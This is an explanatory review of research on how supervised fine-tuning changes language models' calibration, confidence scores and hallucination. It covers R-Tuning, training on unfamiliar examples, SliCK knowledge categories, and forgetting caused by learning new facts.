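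After SFT, PRR was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations (significantly in 43) and better in 104 (significantly in 47). The researchers conclude that SFT substantially changes how useful confidence scores are, but in an unpredictable direction.

These counts seem to contain a sign error, because the 112 deteriorations appear to be just the negative numbers in the table. Some scores rise with confidence, such as the average log probability of the tokens, and others fall, such as the entropy of the tokens. For BART on SQuAD, PRR changed by +0.626 with token probability and by −0.638 with token entropy. The two scores measure nearly the same thing, so both changes are improvements. An appendix to the paper explains that paired scores mirror each other in this way.

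With the signs aligned, the results depend much more clearly on the task. For almost every score, SFT improved the ranking on SQuAD for all six models and on translation for five, but worsened it on mathematics for four. The mathematics result is the least certain, because an appendix table of PRR before and after training does not match the changes in the main table.

A comparison with the model before SFT has another weakness. A model that has not yet learned a task may respond with text that isn't an attempt at an answer, and then its confidence has little to do with answer quality. So the researchers also compared each model after one epoch with the same model at the end of training. PRR fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of the falls were significant. An improvement in one score appears as a fall in its mirror image, so this suggests few significant changes in either direction.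 Most of the clear change therefore took place in the first epoch, while the models were learning what the task was.

Later epochs could still matter in individual cases. In ten-epoch training runs, PRR fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, although this was the largest of many changes. For Qwen2.5-14B on translation, the score that ranked answers best in early epochs was no longer the best in later ones.

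They also varied the number of training examples between 100 and 2,000. With a fixed number of epochs, more examples also meant more training steps, and PRR differed significantly between sizes in 31 of the 216 combinations. When they fixed the number of steps at 2,500, only 13 combinations differed significantly, so training length may account for much of the apparent effect of dataset size.

### Token probabilities and agreement between outputs

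The same study followed individual test answers from the first epoch to the end of training. The researchers call a change relatively overconfident if confidence rose while answer quality fell, and relatively underconfident if confidence fell while quality rose. When confidence was measured by average token probability, five of the six models tended towards relative overconfidence. The tendency was clearest for Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, where 51% of changes were relatively overconfident and 12% relatively underconfident. The sixth model, Flan-T5, tended towards relative underconfidence, which accounted for 80% of its changes on translation.

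Token probabilities rose from epoch to epoch for most answers, whether or not the answers improved, as one would expect from a loss that keeps raising the probability of the training text. On SQuAD and GSM8K, answers that resembled the training data also tended to receive slightly higher confidence. So after SFT, a token probability can be high partly because the answer resembles the training data. Higher confidence may still improve calibration for answers that were underconfident before.

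For comparison, the researchers ran each model three times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and scored how much the outputs differed. A lower score therefore means higher confidence. With this score, the changes tended towards relative underconfidence. But if the researchers did not reverse the score for this analysis, a model whose outputs agreed more as its answers improved would have counted as underconfident. The finding also doesn't apply directly to sampling confidence, which uses the whole network.

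The last experiment tested whether confidence could pick out correct answers after the models were fine-tuned on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC fell in 35 of 72 cases, but this count has the same problem with signs. After training, all twelve scores for the four larger models had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.57, so none separated right from wrong answers well.

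### Training on the labels of a decision task

SFT clearly improved calibration in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, the comparison with GRPO from the previous section. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of one task, either answering multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA or labeling messages from OpenAI's moderation dataset as safe or unsafe. They measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token.

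The researchers used a second dataset for each task to test the models under distribution shift, meaning on data unlike the training data. OpenBookQA contains other multiple-choice questions, and XSTest includes harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The table gives averages over the three model sizes.

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after GRPO | ECE before | ECE after SFT | ECE after GRPO |
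|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0% | 76.3% | 79.8% | 0.226 | 0.074 | 0.187 |
| OpenBookQA (shifted) | 86.3% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 0.123 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| OpenAI moderation | 79.4% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 0.193 | 0.042 | 0.113 |
| XSTest (shifted) | 79.8% | 83.0% | 84.6% | 0.189 | 0.090 | 0.153 |

SFT gave the lowest ECE for every model on every test set. The starting models' calibration had almost as much room to improve as their error rate allowed. On CommonsenseQA, they got 25% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.226, close to the 0.25 they would have had if they were always certain. After GRPO, the error rate was 20.2% and the ECE was 0.187, so GRPO reduced ECE mainly by making more answers correct, while confidence stayed close to 1.

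The improvement from SFT carried over to new data, but only partly on the moderation task. There, ECE was more than twice as high on XSTest as on the training task, but still less than half its level before training. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones transferred less well. SFT raised the average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.82 on the moderation data but only from 0.69 to 0.70 on XSTest. This suggests that the models mostly carried over a lower overall level of confidence. The shift was also fairly mild, since the models still had to pick from options or apply the same two labels.

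The comparison between SFT and GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because SFT trained the models to answer immediately, while GRPO had them write out their reasoning first. In another experiment, the same study replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 1.

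The final token mostly reflects the conclusion the reasoning has reached, and any uncertainty lies in which reasoning the model writes. Measuring confidence by sampling repeated answers would capture this uncertainty, because attempts at a hard question may end in different answers. The GRPO models might look less overconfident by that measure. The researchers also chose each model's best checkpoint by its test-set results, so the figures for both methods are probably somewhat too good.

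### What could explain the opposite results

No single experiment varies all the factors that differ between these studies, so any explanation of their conflicting results is an inference. The most obvious explanation is that the starting models differed in calibration. Zhu and colleagues began with a base model, and base models tend to be well calibrated, so SFT could easily worsen its calibration. The Qwen3 models had already been post-trained, and their confidence was near its maximum on almost every answer, so SFT could hardly raise it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found high ECEs in many released chat models, which suggests that developers who fine-tune such models often start with one that is already poorly calibrated.

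The studies also differ in how closely the training examples match the test. The Qwen3 models were trained on correct labels for the kind of decision they were tested on. LLaMA-7B was trained to answer general requests, but Zhu and colleagues tested it on predicting web text, names and exam answers. Nothing in its training data showed how confident it should be on those tests.

The MMLU results may help explain why the two cases differ. After one epoch, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model, perhaps because it had learned to follow the format of the questions. Its calibration then worsened as training continued. If models learn the format early and overfit later, a short run can improve calibration while a longer one harms it. The Qwen3 experiment had at most about 80 SFT steps, all with LoRA, so it may have ended before overfitting became a problem. This timing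 does not explain all of Zhu and colleagues' results, because some of their models were worse calibrated from the first epoch.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, since PRR and ECE can both rise in the same model. Studies that all use ECE can also differ. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) at first found that instruction-following training did not always harm calibration, but under stricter analysis conditions they found that it consistently did.

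To separate the effect of the starting model from that of the match between training and test data, one could train a base model and its chat version on general instructions and, in separate runs, on task labels. If the starting model matters most, the chat version's calibration should improve with either dataset. If the match matters most, both models should be well calibrated after training on the labels and poorly calibrated after training on the general instructions.

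## Learning from demonstrations written by someone who knows more

A correct training answer can contain a fact that the model doesn't know. In a 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up. His argument is about what the model asserts, and it doesn't imply that the probabilities the model assigns to its answers also become too high. Under simple assumptions, those probabilities stay calibrated.

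### Schulman's argument

The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported the talk, and Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, retold the argument at greater length. It rests on five premises:

1. A pretrained model holds a store of facts, which Schulman pictures as a knowledge graph inside the network. For simple questions, the model can also estimate whether it knows the answer.
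2. Fine-tuning mostly teaches the model how to use this store and adds little to it.
3. The people who write the training answers know some facts that the model doesn't, and they can't tell which facts those are.
4. The training loss rewards the written answer whether or not the model knows it.
5. The model carries over what it learns from these examples to new questions.

The Decoder's report gives two examples of training questions. The first is about the genre of Star Wars. If the model has already learned that the answer is science fiction, this question trains it to look up a fact and report it. The second is about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, which is "Solo". If that title never appeared in pretraining, the model can't look it up, but it can still lower its loss by learning to answer such questions with a plausible title. Replying "I don't know" would raise the loss,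 because no training answer contains those words. So the model gives a specific answer to new questions whether or not it has learned the correct one.

A demonstrator can also make the opposite mistake and answer "I don't know" to a question the model could answer correctly, which trains the model to withhold facts. Schulman suggests using SFT to teach a model the phrases for expressing doubt or questioning a premise, then reinforcement learning to teach it when to use them. Reinforcement learning can do this because wrong guesses earn low scores.

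The argument is weakest where it generalises from the training examples to new questions. Goldberg points out that a model could memorise that the film is called "Solo", which would teach it nothing about other questions. He assumes this is harmless, and Gekhman and colleagues later tested that assumption. A reader of his post objected that the argument only works if fine-tuning doesn't change the facts the model has stored. Training all the weights could add the missing fact, much as pretraining does.

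Another reader cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which SFT models hallucinated less than both the base models and the RLHF models. But that paper counted hallucinations on tasks such as summarising an article, where the answer should use only the supplied text. Schulman's argument is about questions a model has to answer from memory.

### A demonstrator who knows every answer

Suppose a demonstrator answers 1,000 questions about who directed a film, always in the form "The director was" followed by the correct name. The model already knows 500 of the names. For each of the other films, it can narrow the choice to four directors who seem equally likely, one of whom is right. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

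Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so on the 500 unknown films it is lowest when the model gives each of the four candidates a probability of 0.25. If the model reaches this minimum instead of memorising the names, then on new films of the same kind it will give its answer a probability of about 1 for half of them and 0.25 for the rest. Mean confidence and accuracy will both be 0.625, and the probabilities will be perfectly calibrated.

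The wording turns out differently. Let $h$ be the probability that the model opens its answer with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The demonstrator never does this, so each training example adds

$$-\ln(1-h)$$

to the loss. This is 0.69 at $h = 0.5$ and zero at $h = 0$. The model therefore learns never to hedge, even when it is choosing between four names. If a reader takes a flat statement to mean certainty, the overconfidence gap is 0.375 over all the films and 0.75 over the unknown ones.

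The same training produces both results because log loss rewards the model for predicting what the demonstrator will write. The model can predict the phrasing exactly but not which name will appear, so its probability stays spread over four names. If the demonstrator had hedged on 10% of the questions, the model would have learned to hedge about 10% of the time, on the kind of film the demonstrator was unsure about. This hedging would help only if the questions the demonstrator couldn't answer tended to be the ones the model couldn't answer either.

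A developer could detect the model's uncertainty by reading the token probabilities or sampling the answer many times, but a user who asks once sees only one name, stated confidently.

### Imitating ChatGPT

The demonstrator can also be another model. In 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on answers from OpenAI's models, as in the Alpaca dataset. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more, because it would learn to give the same kind of answers with fewer facts to draw on. Goldberg added that the small model might also copy ChatGPT's refusals on questions it could have answered. (A teacher that has seen the solution to a problem is an extreme case of the same mismatch.)

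*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), which appeared soon after the talk, found that imitation improved open models' style and instruction following, but did much less for their factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble telling the imitation models from the proprietary ones despite these differences. We would expect these results if the models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. They are indirect evidence for Schulman's prediction, because a small model could be less factual than ChatGPT even if imitation had not made it any worse.

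### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a model carries over from questions it can't answer. They call a question unfamiliar if it requires knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. Learning the individual answers to such questions is hard, so they expect the model to learn the one distribution of answers that fits them best as a group:

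$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$. In SFT, $s_i$ is the target answer, $L$ is log loss, and $P_{\text{unf}}$ is just how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call it a "blind guess", because it ignores the question. Their hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model falls back on this guess when a new question is unfamiliar.

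They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with LoRA on MMLU questions. A question counted as familiar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability of at least about 0.70. Half of the training examples were unfamiliar. In one training set, the target letters A to D were equally common throughout. In the other, half of the unfamiliar examples had B as the target and half had C.

Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's average probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

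Kang and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but their result has implications for it. Suppose each of the four letters is correct equally often among the unfamiliar test questions. A model that gives each letter a probability of 0.25 is calibrated on those questions, while one that splits its probability evenly between B and C is overconfident, because its confidence is 0.5 and it is right only a quarter of the time. This assumes that the predictions on single questions are spread as evenly as the averages. The same averages could also come from confident guesses that differ from question to question.

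The second experiment used TriviaQA, where models write a short answer. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They compared three training sets:

- one with the correct answer to every question;
- one with "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question;
- one with the same share of "I don't know" answers, but not reserved for unfamiliar questions.

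On familiar test questions, the models trained on the first two sets mostly answered correctly. As questions became less familiar, the model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong ones, as Schulman's argument predicts, while the model trained with the relabelled examples said "I don't know" more often. The control model's responses didn't depend on familiarity. It had seen just as many admissions of ignorance, so the difference came from whether those admissions matched the gaps in the model's own knowledge.

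The results support Schulman's account of the problem, but they count against Goldberg's stronger claim that fixing it requires reinforcement learning. Sampling from the base model was enough to identify the questions it couldn't answer, and SFT then taught the model when to abstain.

Reinforcement learning also depended on the details. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also earned −3, the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. When it earned 0, the model learned to abstain. With a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is

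$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3,$$

which is above 0 only if $p$ is greater than 0.6 but above −3 for any chance of success at all. The researchers had also first used SFT to make the model say "I don't know" on 40% of questions, since reinforcement learning can't reward a response that the model never gives.

Relabelling is harder for long answers, because a good biography of a little-known person should leave out the details unfamiliar to the model and keep the rest. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on opening sentences from Wikipedia, only 47% of the claims in its biographies and 45% of those in its plot summaries of books and films were true. In the examples they print, the model gave about as much detail on obscure subjects as on famous ones. It wrongly described the puppet series *Sam and Friends* as being about a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. Further training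 by reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar claims, raised the share of true claims to 64% for biographies and 80% for plot summaries, partly by making the answers less specific.

All of these experiments started from one 7B model, and the test questions came from the same source as the training questions. A general chat model is trained on many kinds of requests, so the answers in its unfamiliar training examples vary more and its fallback behaviour is harder to predict.

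### R-Tuning and needless refusals

Replacing an answer with "I don't know" throws away a correct answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a method that keeps it. They first ask the pretrained model every question in the training set and check its answers. Each training example then consists of the question, the correct answer, a prompt asking whether the model is sure, and "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. After one epoch of ordinary SFT on these examples, the model can express doubt about an answer without refusing to give it.

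Zhang and colleagues compared this with SFT on the correct answers alone, using MMLU and ParaRel, a set of factual questions. They trained on half of the subject areas in each dataset and used the other half as an out-of-domain test.

The table gives average precision (AP) in percent, first for ordinary SFT and then for R-Tuning. AP is calculated by ranking the answers from most to least confident, finding the share of answers up to each correct one that are right, and averaging these shares. For R-Tuning, confidence combined the probability of the answer with the probability of the words about being sure.

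| Test set | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 92.9 / 93.2 | 93.3 / 93.6 | 94.0 / 94.4 |
| ParaRel, other subjects | 68.4 / 69.4 | 78.1 / 74.6 | 64.1 / 77.3 |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 24.2 / 25.0 | 58.2 / 59.1 | 51.9 / 68.9 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 26.1 / 24.8 | 66.4 / 68.7 | 67.4 / 77.4 |

R-Tuning did better than ordinary SFT in ten of the twelve comparisons, but most of the gains were small. The three gains of ten points or more all came from the 13B model. In two of them, the 13B model had a lower AP than the 7B model after ordinary SFT, so a poor baseline run may explain part of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues trained on five datasets at once, R-Tuning also had a higher AP on a sixth dataset that the models had not seen.

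The R-Tuning paper concludes that its method improves calibration, but AP can't establish this. Like the prediction-rejection ratio in the previous section, AP depends on how confidence ranks the answers, and it also rises with accuracy. The results do support the claim that a model can learn to express doubt about the answers it is more likely to get wrong.

R-Tuning was also clearly more accurate than ordinary SFT on the questions it answered. But this figure leaves out refused questions that the model would have got right, so a model could reach 100% by answering only its ten easiest questions.

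The number of correct answers lost depends on how the method decides what the model knows. A variant called R-Tuning-U decides this without an answer key. It samples ten answers to each question, ranks the questions by how much the answers disagree, and labels the half with the most disagreement "unsure". This trains the model's wording to follow its sampling confidence, and it generally produced a higher AP than the original method. But R-Tuning-U labels half the questions "unsure" however many the model can answer. If a model could answer 80% of the training questions, at least 30% of all the examples would teach it to doubt a correct answer.

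Kang and colleagues' rule for TriviaQA has a similar drawback. It assigns "I don't know" to questions with at most 5 correct answers out of 12 samples, so a model that follows the rule exactly will refuse questions it has up to a 42% chance of answering correctly. Whether such a refusal is needless depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, answering at a 42% chance would lose 0.92 points on average, so refusing is better, but if wrong answers carried no penalty, the model should always try to answer.

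### Tracing stated confidence to training examples

Ordinary SFT datasets contain few answers followed by a percentage, so it's unclear where a chat model learns which number to give when someone asks how confident it is. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) looks for the source in the published training data of the OLMo models and of Tülu 3 8B. The paper's method, TracVC, first has a model answer a factual question and state the probability that its answer is right. It then uses word overlap to retrieve ten training texts that resemble the question and answer, and ten that resemble the request for a probability and the model's reply.

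To estimate a text's influence, the researchers compute the gradient of the loss on that text, which is the direction in which training on it would move the model. They do the same for the exchange in which the model states its confidence and take the cosine similarity of the two gradients. They then compare each text about the content with each text about confidence, which gives 100 pairs per question. The score is the number of pairs in which the text about the content has more influence, divided by the number in which the text about confidence does.

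Over all five question sets, the score was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B, 1.16 for OLMo-7B and 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, which means the texts about content had more influence in about 59%, 54% and 44% of pairs. Xia and colleagues conclude that the 13B model may have learned how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. This is close to what we would expect for wording from the film example.

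The evidence for this is weak. The texts about content had the higher mean influence even for OLMo2-13B, so the result for that model depends on how one summarises the scores. The scores also hardly changed when Xia and colleagues left the stated probability out of the calculation, which gave 1.41, 1.17 and 0.75. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also suggests that the method mostly measures which texts resemble the question and the prompt, and does little to explain why a model states 95% rather than 60%.

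Xia and colleagues also compared the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The later stages raised the score for OLMo-7B and Tülu 3 but not for the two OLMo2 models, and they generally didn't move it across 1. The researchers suggest that pretraining may determine which kind of text has more influence. But every checkpoint had already been through SFT, so SFT could equally have determined this.

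## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that memorising new facts makes a model worse at recalling old ones, mostly when training continues well past the point of best performance. Their paper, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. The result contradicts Goldberg's assumption that memorising an unfamiliar answer does not harm a model's other knowledge.

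The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relation. For example, "Paris", "located in" and "France" become the question "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". The training and test questions covered the same 12 relations, and a second test set covered seven others. The researchers removed any training example that shared a subject or an object with the test set, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining. Every training set had 6,142 examples, and fine-tuning updated all the weights.

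### How SliCK sorts facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested which facts the base model already knew by asking it each question 170 times. They used ten prompts per relation, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt they recorded one greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at every step, and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, a setting that favours likely tokens. Their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), sorts facts into four categories.

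| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | 23.5% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result | 25.8% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17.7% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 33.0% |

For example, the model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, so that fact is HighlyKnown. It sometimes gave the correct capital of Toledo District, Punta Gorda, and sometimes answered Belmopan, so that fact is MaybeKnown.

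SliCK counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers by hand, 90 were wrong, and the others were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference. The model may therefore know some of the facts in the Unknown category, but there can't be many, because none of the models trained on a single category or on the natural mix answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. They also tried sorting facts by P(True), the probability the model gives to a proposed answer being correct. When the two methods labelled the same share of facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model could answer more of those labelled by P(True) than of those labelled by SliCK.

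### Slow learning and lost accuracy

The main experiment varied the share of Unknown examples while keeping the training set's size and mix of relations fixed. Each run lasted 50 epochs, after which the model answered every training question correctly. The researchers also recorded the result at early stopping, the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate development set, which came after 5 to 10 epochs.

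The models learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. At early stopping they had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Test accuracy was lower when the training set contained more Unknown examples, and the difference grew with longer training. With equal shares of known and Unknown examples, accuracy was 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs.

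A training set with more Unknown examples also has fewer known ones, which could by itself lower accuracy. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models trained only on known examples had lost little accuracy and were clearly more accurate than those trained on the full set, by a margin that grew with the number of Unknown examples deleted.

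The researchers summarised all these runs with a linear regression,

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the training set and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning Unknown examples that make up a tenth of the training set costs 0.83 percentage points of test accuracy, and learning as many known ones gains 0.73. The regression explains 86% of the variance.

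On the seven relations absent from training, the intercept was 36.2, the coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0, and the fit explained 95% of the variance. Learning where unfamiliar places are located therefore made the model slightly less accurate on questions about who founded a company. The largest fall in accuracy was about 6 points on these relations, compared with 14 on the trained ones.

The regression describes the direction of the effect better than it predicts accuracy. For the training set that is half Known and half Unknown examples, it predicts at most 40.6% accuracy, when the model has learned every Known example and no Unknown ones, but the model reached 43.0%. The data points are successive epochs of the same runs, so they aren't independent, and the line would probably fit new runs less well.

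### Which old facts suffer

Gekhman and colleagues then trained a separate model on each category. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at early stopping and after 50 epochs.

| Training examples | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
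| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 epochs of training on Unknown facts, the model failed 44% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly with every prompt. Training on WeaklyKnown examples caused a similar but smaller loss. Training on MaybeKnown examples, rather than the safer HighlyKnown ones, gave the best overall accuracy. With early stopping, the model trained on MaybeKnown examples answered 69.9% of MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for the model trained on HighlyKnown examples.

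Relabelling also prevented the damage. When the researchers replaced the answers to the Unknown half of a training set with "I don't know", 61.8% of the model's answers were correct, both at early stopping and after 50 epochs. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at early stopping and 55.6% after 50 epochs. At early stopping, relabelling reduced correct answers from 43.0% to 36.3% of all questions, and wrong answers from 57.0% to 22.4%.

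### Wrong answers and overconfidence

Gekhman and colleagues measured wrong answers, not calibration. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning, however much probability the model gives the wrong answer. After training on Unknown facts, the model's accuracy on the HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Its overconfidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) would be zero if its mean confidence on those questions also fell to 55.8%, but 0.40 if confidence stayed at 95.6%. Distinguishing these cases would require recording the model's confidence in the same answers before and after training.

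*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did measure calibration and found that unknown examples improved it. The researchers fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA. They used SliCK to separate known from unknown questions and mixed them in six ratios, from all unknown to all known, in training sets of equal size. On OpenBookQA and two other benchmarks, ECE tended to rise with the share of known questions in the training set. During training on known questions, confidence kept rising after test accuracy levelled off at about 200 steps, whereas the two rose together during training on unknown questions.

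Wang and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the model fits known examples. The way they selected the examples may also explain much of it. On a set of known questions, the model's top option is nearly always right, so the log loss is lowest when the model gives that option a probability near 1. If the model still does this on ordinary test questions, where its top option is right 80% of the time, it will be overconfident by about 0.2. On a set of unknown questions, the top option is wrong, so training lowers the probability the model gives it.

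Multiple-choice questions also differ from isolated facts because practice on some questions can make a model better at others, while learning where one town is doesn't help it locate another. Even so, the experiment shows that unknown examples can reduce overconfidence, so the accuracy losses in Gekhman and colleagues' models aren't enough to conclude that those models became overconfident.

### Confident predictions about people the model has never met

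Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, measured a language model's confidence about unfamiliar names in a setting where the correct confidence is known. They trained a small model (44 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of invented people, usually 64,000 of them. Each person had a unique name and six randomly chosen attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The biographies stated these attributes in varied sentences, always with the name before the attribute.

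A person's name does not predict their university, so the best prediction for someone the model has never read about assigns each university a probability equal to its overall frequency. The log loss of that prediction is the entropy of the distribution, which Zucchet and colleagues call the no-knowledge baseline. All values of an attribute are equally common, so the baseline for an attribute with $K$ possible values is $\ln K$.

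A loss above this baseline on unseen people is a sign of overconfidence. Log loss is strictly proper, so the loss can exceed the baseline only if the model's probabilities are no longer uniform, which means that some values get more probability than they should. Suppose there are 100 universities (an invented number) and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.5, spreading the rest evenly. Its expected loss is

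$$-0.01\ln 0.5 - 0.99\ln\frac{0.5}{99} = 5.24,$$

compared with a baseline of $\ln 100 = 4.61$. It is 50% confident in an answer that is right 1% of the time, an overconfidence gap of 0.49.

Early in training, the model learned how common each value was. Its loss then stayed at this baseline for a period roughly proportional to the number of people in the data. During this period it had not yet learned anything about individuals, and its predictions were about as uncertain as they should have been. When it began to learn facts about individuals, its loss on 16,000 people who were not in the training data rose above the baseline almost immediately. The model therefore started making confident wrong predictions at about the same time as it learned its first facts.

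The model was overconfident about unseen people, but it still gave its top prediction a lower probability for them than for people in the training data. Its confidence therefore helped separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

This overconfidence arose in pretraining rather than in SFT, and in a model far smaller than PaLM 2-S. But Zucchet and colleagues trained their model repeatedly on text about the same people, much as Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on the same 6,142 questions for 50 epochs. In both cases the model can eventually predict every answer from the name, so staying uncertain about names in general does not reduce its training loss. PaLM 2-S therefore probably also became overconfident about unfamiliar subjects as it memorised the Unknown examples, but nobody has checked this by measuring its confidence.

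### What new people do to old ones

Zucchet and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, although it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The model learned about the new people only with much longer training. Its loss on the original people rose close to the no-knowledge baseline, but it still predicted some of their attributes correctly.

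Mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, a method known as replay, didn't prevent the initial collapse, but it helped the model recover afterwards and reduced the final loss of old knowledge.

The damage came from the new people, not from further training itself. In another run, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the others during pretraining, and the model had about 50% accuracy on the 120,000 rarer people afterward. Fine-tuning on those rarer people raised this to nearly 70% without a sudden collapse.

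To find where the damage occurs, the researchers examined the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and found that attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning. They then trained a tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention to match random keys with values. When it learned new pairs, it lost old ones in much the same way. They conclude that the main damage is in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and store many of a model's facts.

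Fine-tuning with LoRA can also cause forgetting. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), models trained on unknown facts forgot some facts they had been completely sure of. They learned all of 500 unknown facts, but could not learn all of 3,000 within ten epochs.

### Why learning new facts causes forgetting

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) studied the cause in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers fine-tuned it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions, then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts.

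Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first two epochs, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling afterward. Without the Unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%. The fall was slightly smaller in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which ended 11 to 12 points below the runs without Unknown facts. Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew with less certainty, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts in the 1.5B model.

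Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations:

- **Learned guessing.** As in Schulman's argument, SFT teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows. The harm should then be similar for all kinds of unknown facts.
- **Limited capacity.** New facts take up room that old ones need, so the harm should depend on how many facts the model learns.
- **Interference.** Learning a fact about one name also changes the predictions for similar names, so new facts should do the most harm when their names resemble those the model already knows.

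To separate these, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers trained the model on between 1,000 and a million of these facts, and it learned all of them in every run. Learning a million facts reduced held-out accuracy by 39 points when the places had realistic names and by about 4 points when they had random identifiers.

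They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. After 10,000 facts, the loss was 10.3 points for the name-like places, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two replaced and 2.1 for the full identifiers. The loss was larger for names whose internal representations in the base model were closer to those of real cities. Changing the answers from real countries to invented ones or identifiers had little effect, shifting the loss by at most 3 points.

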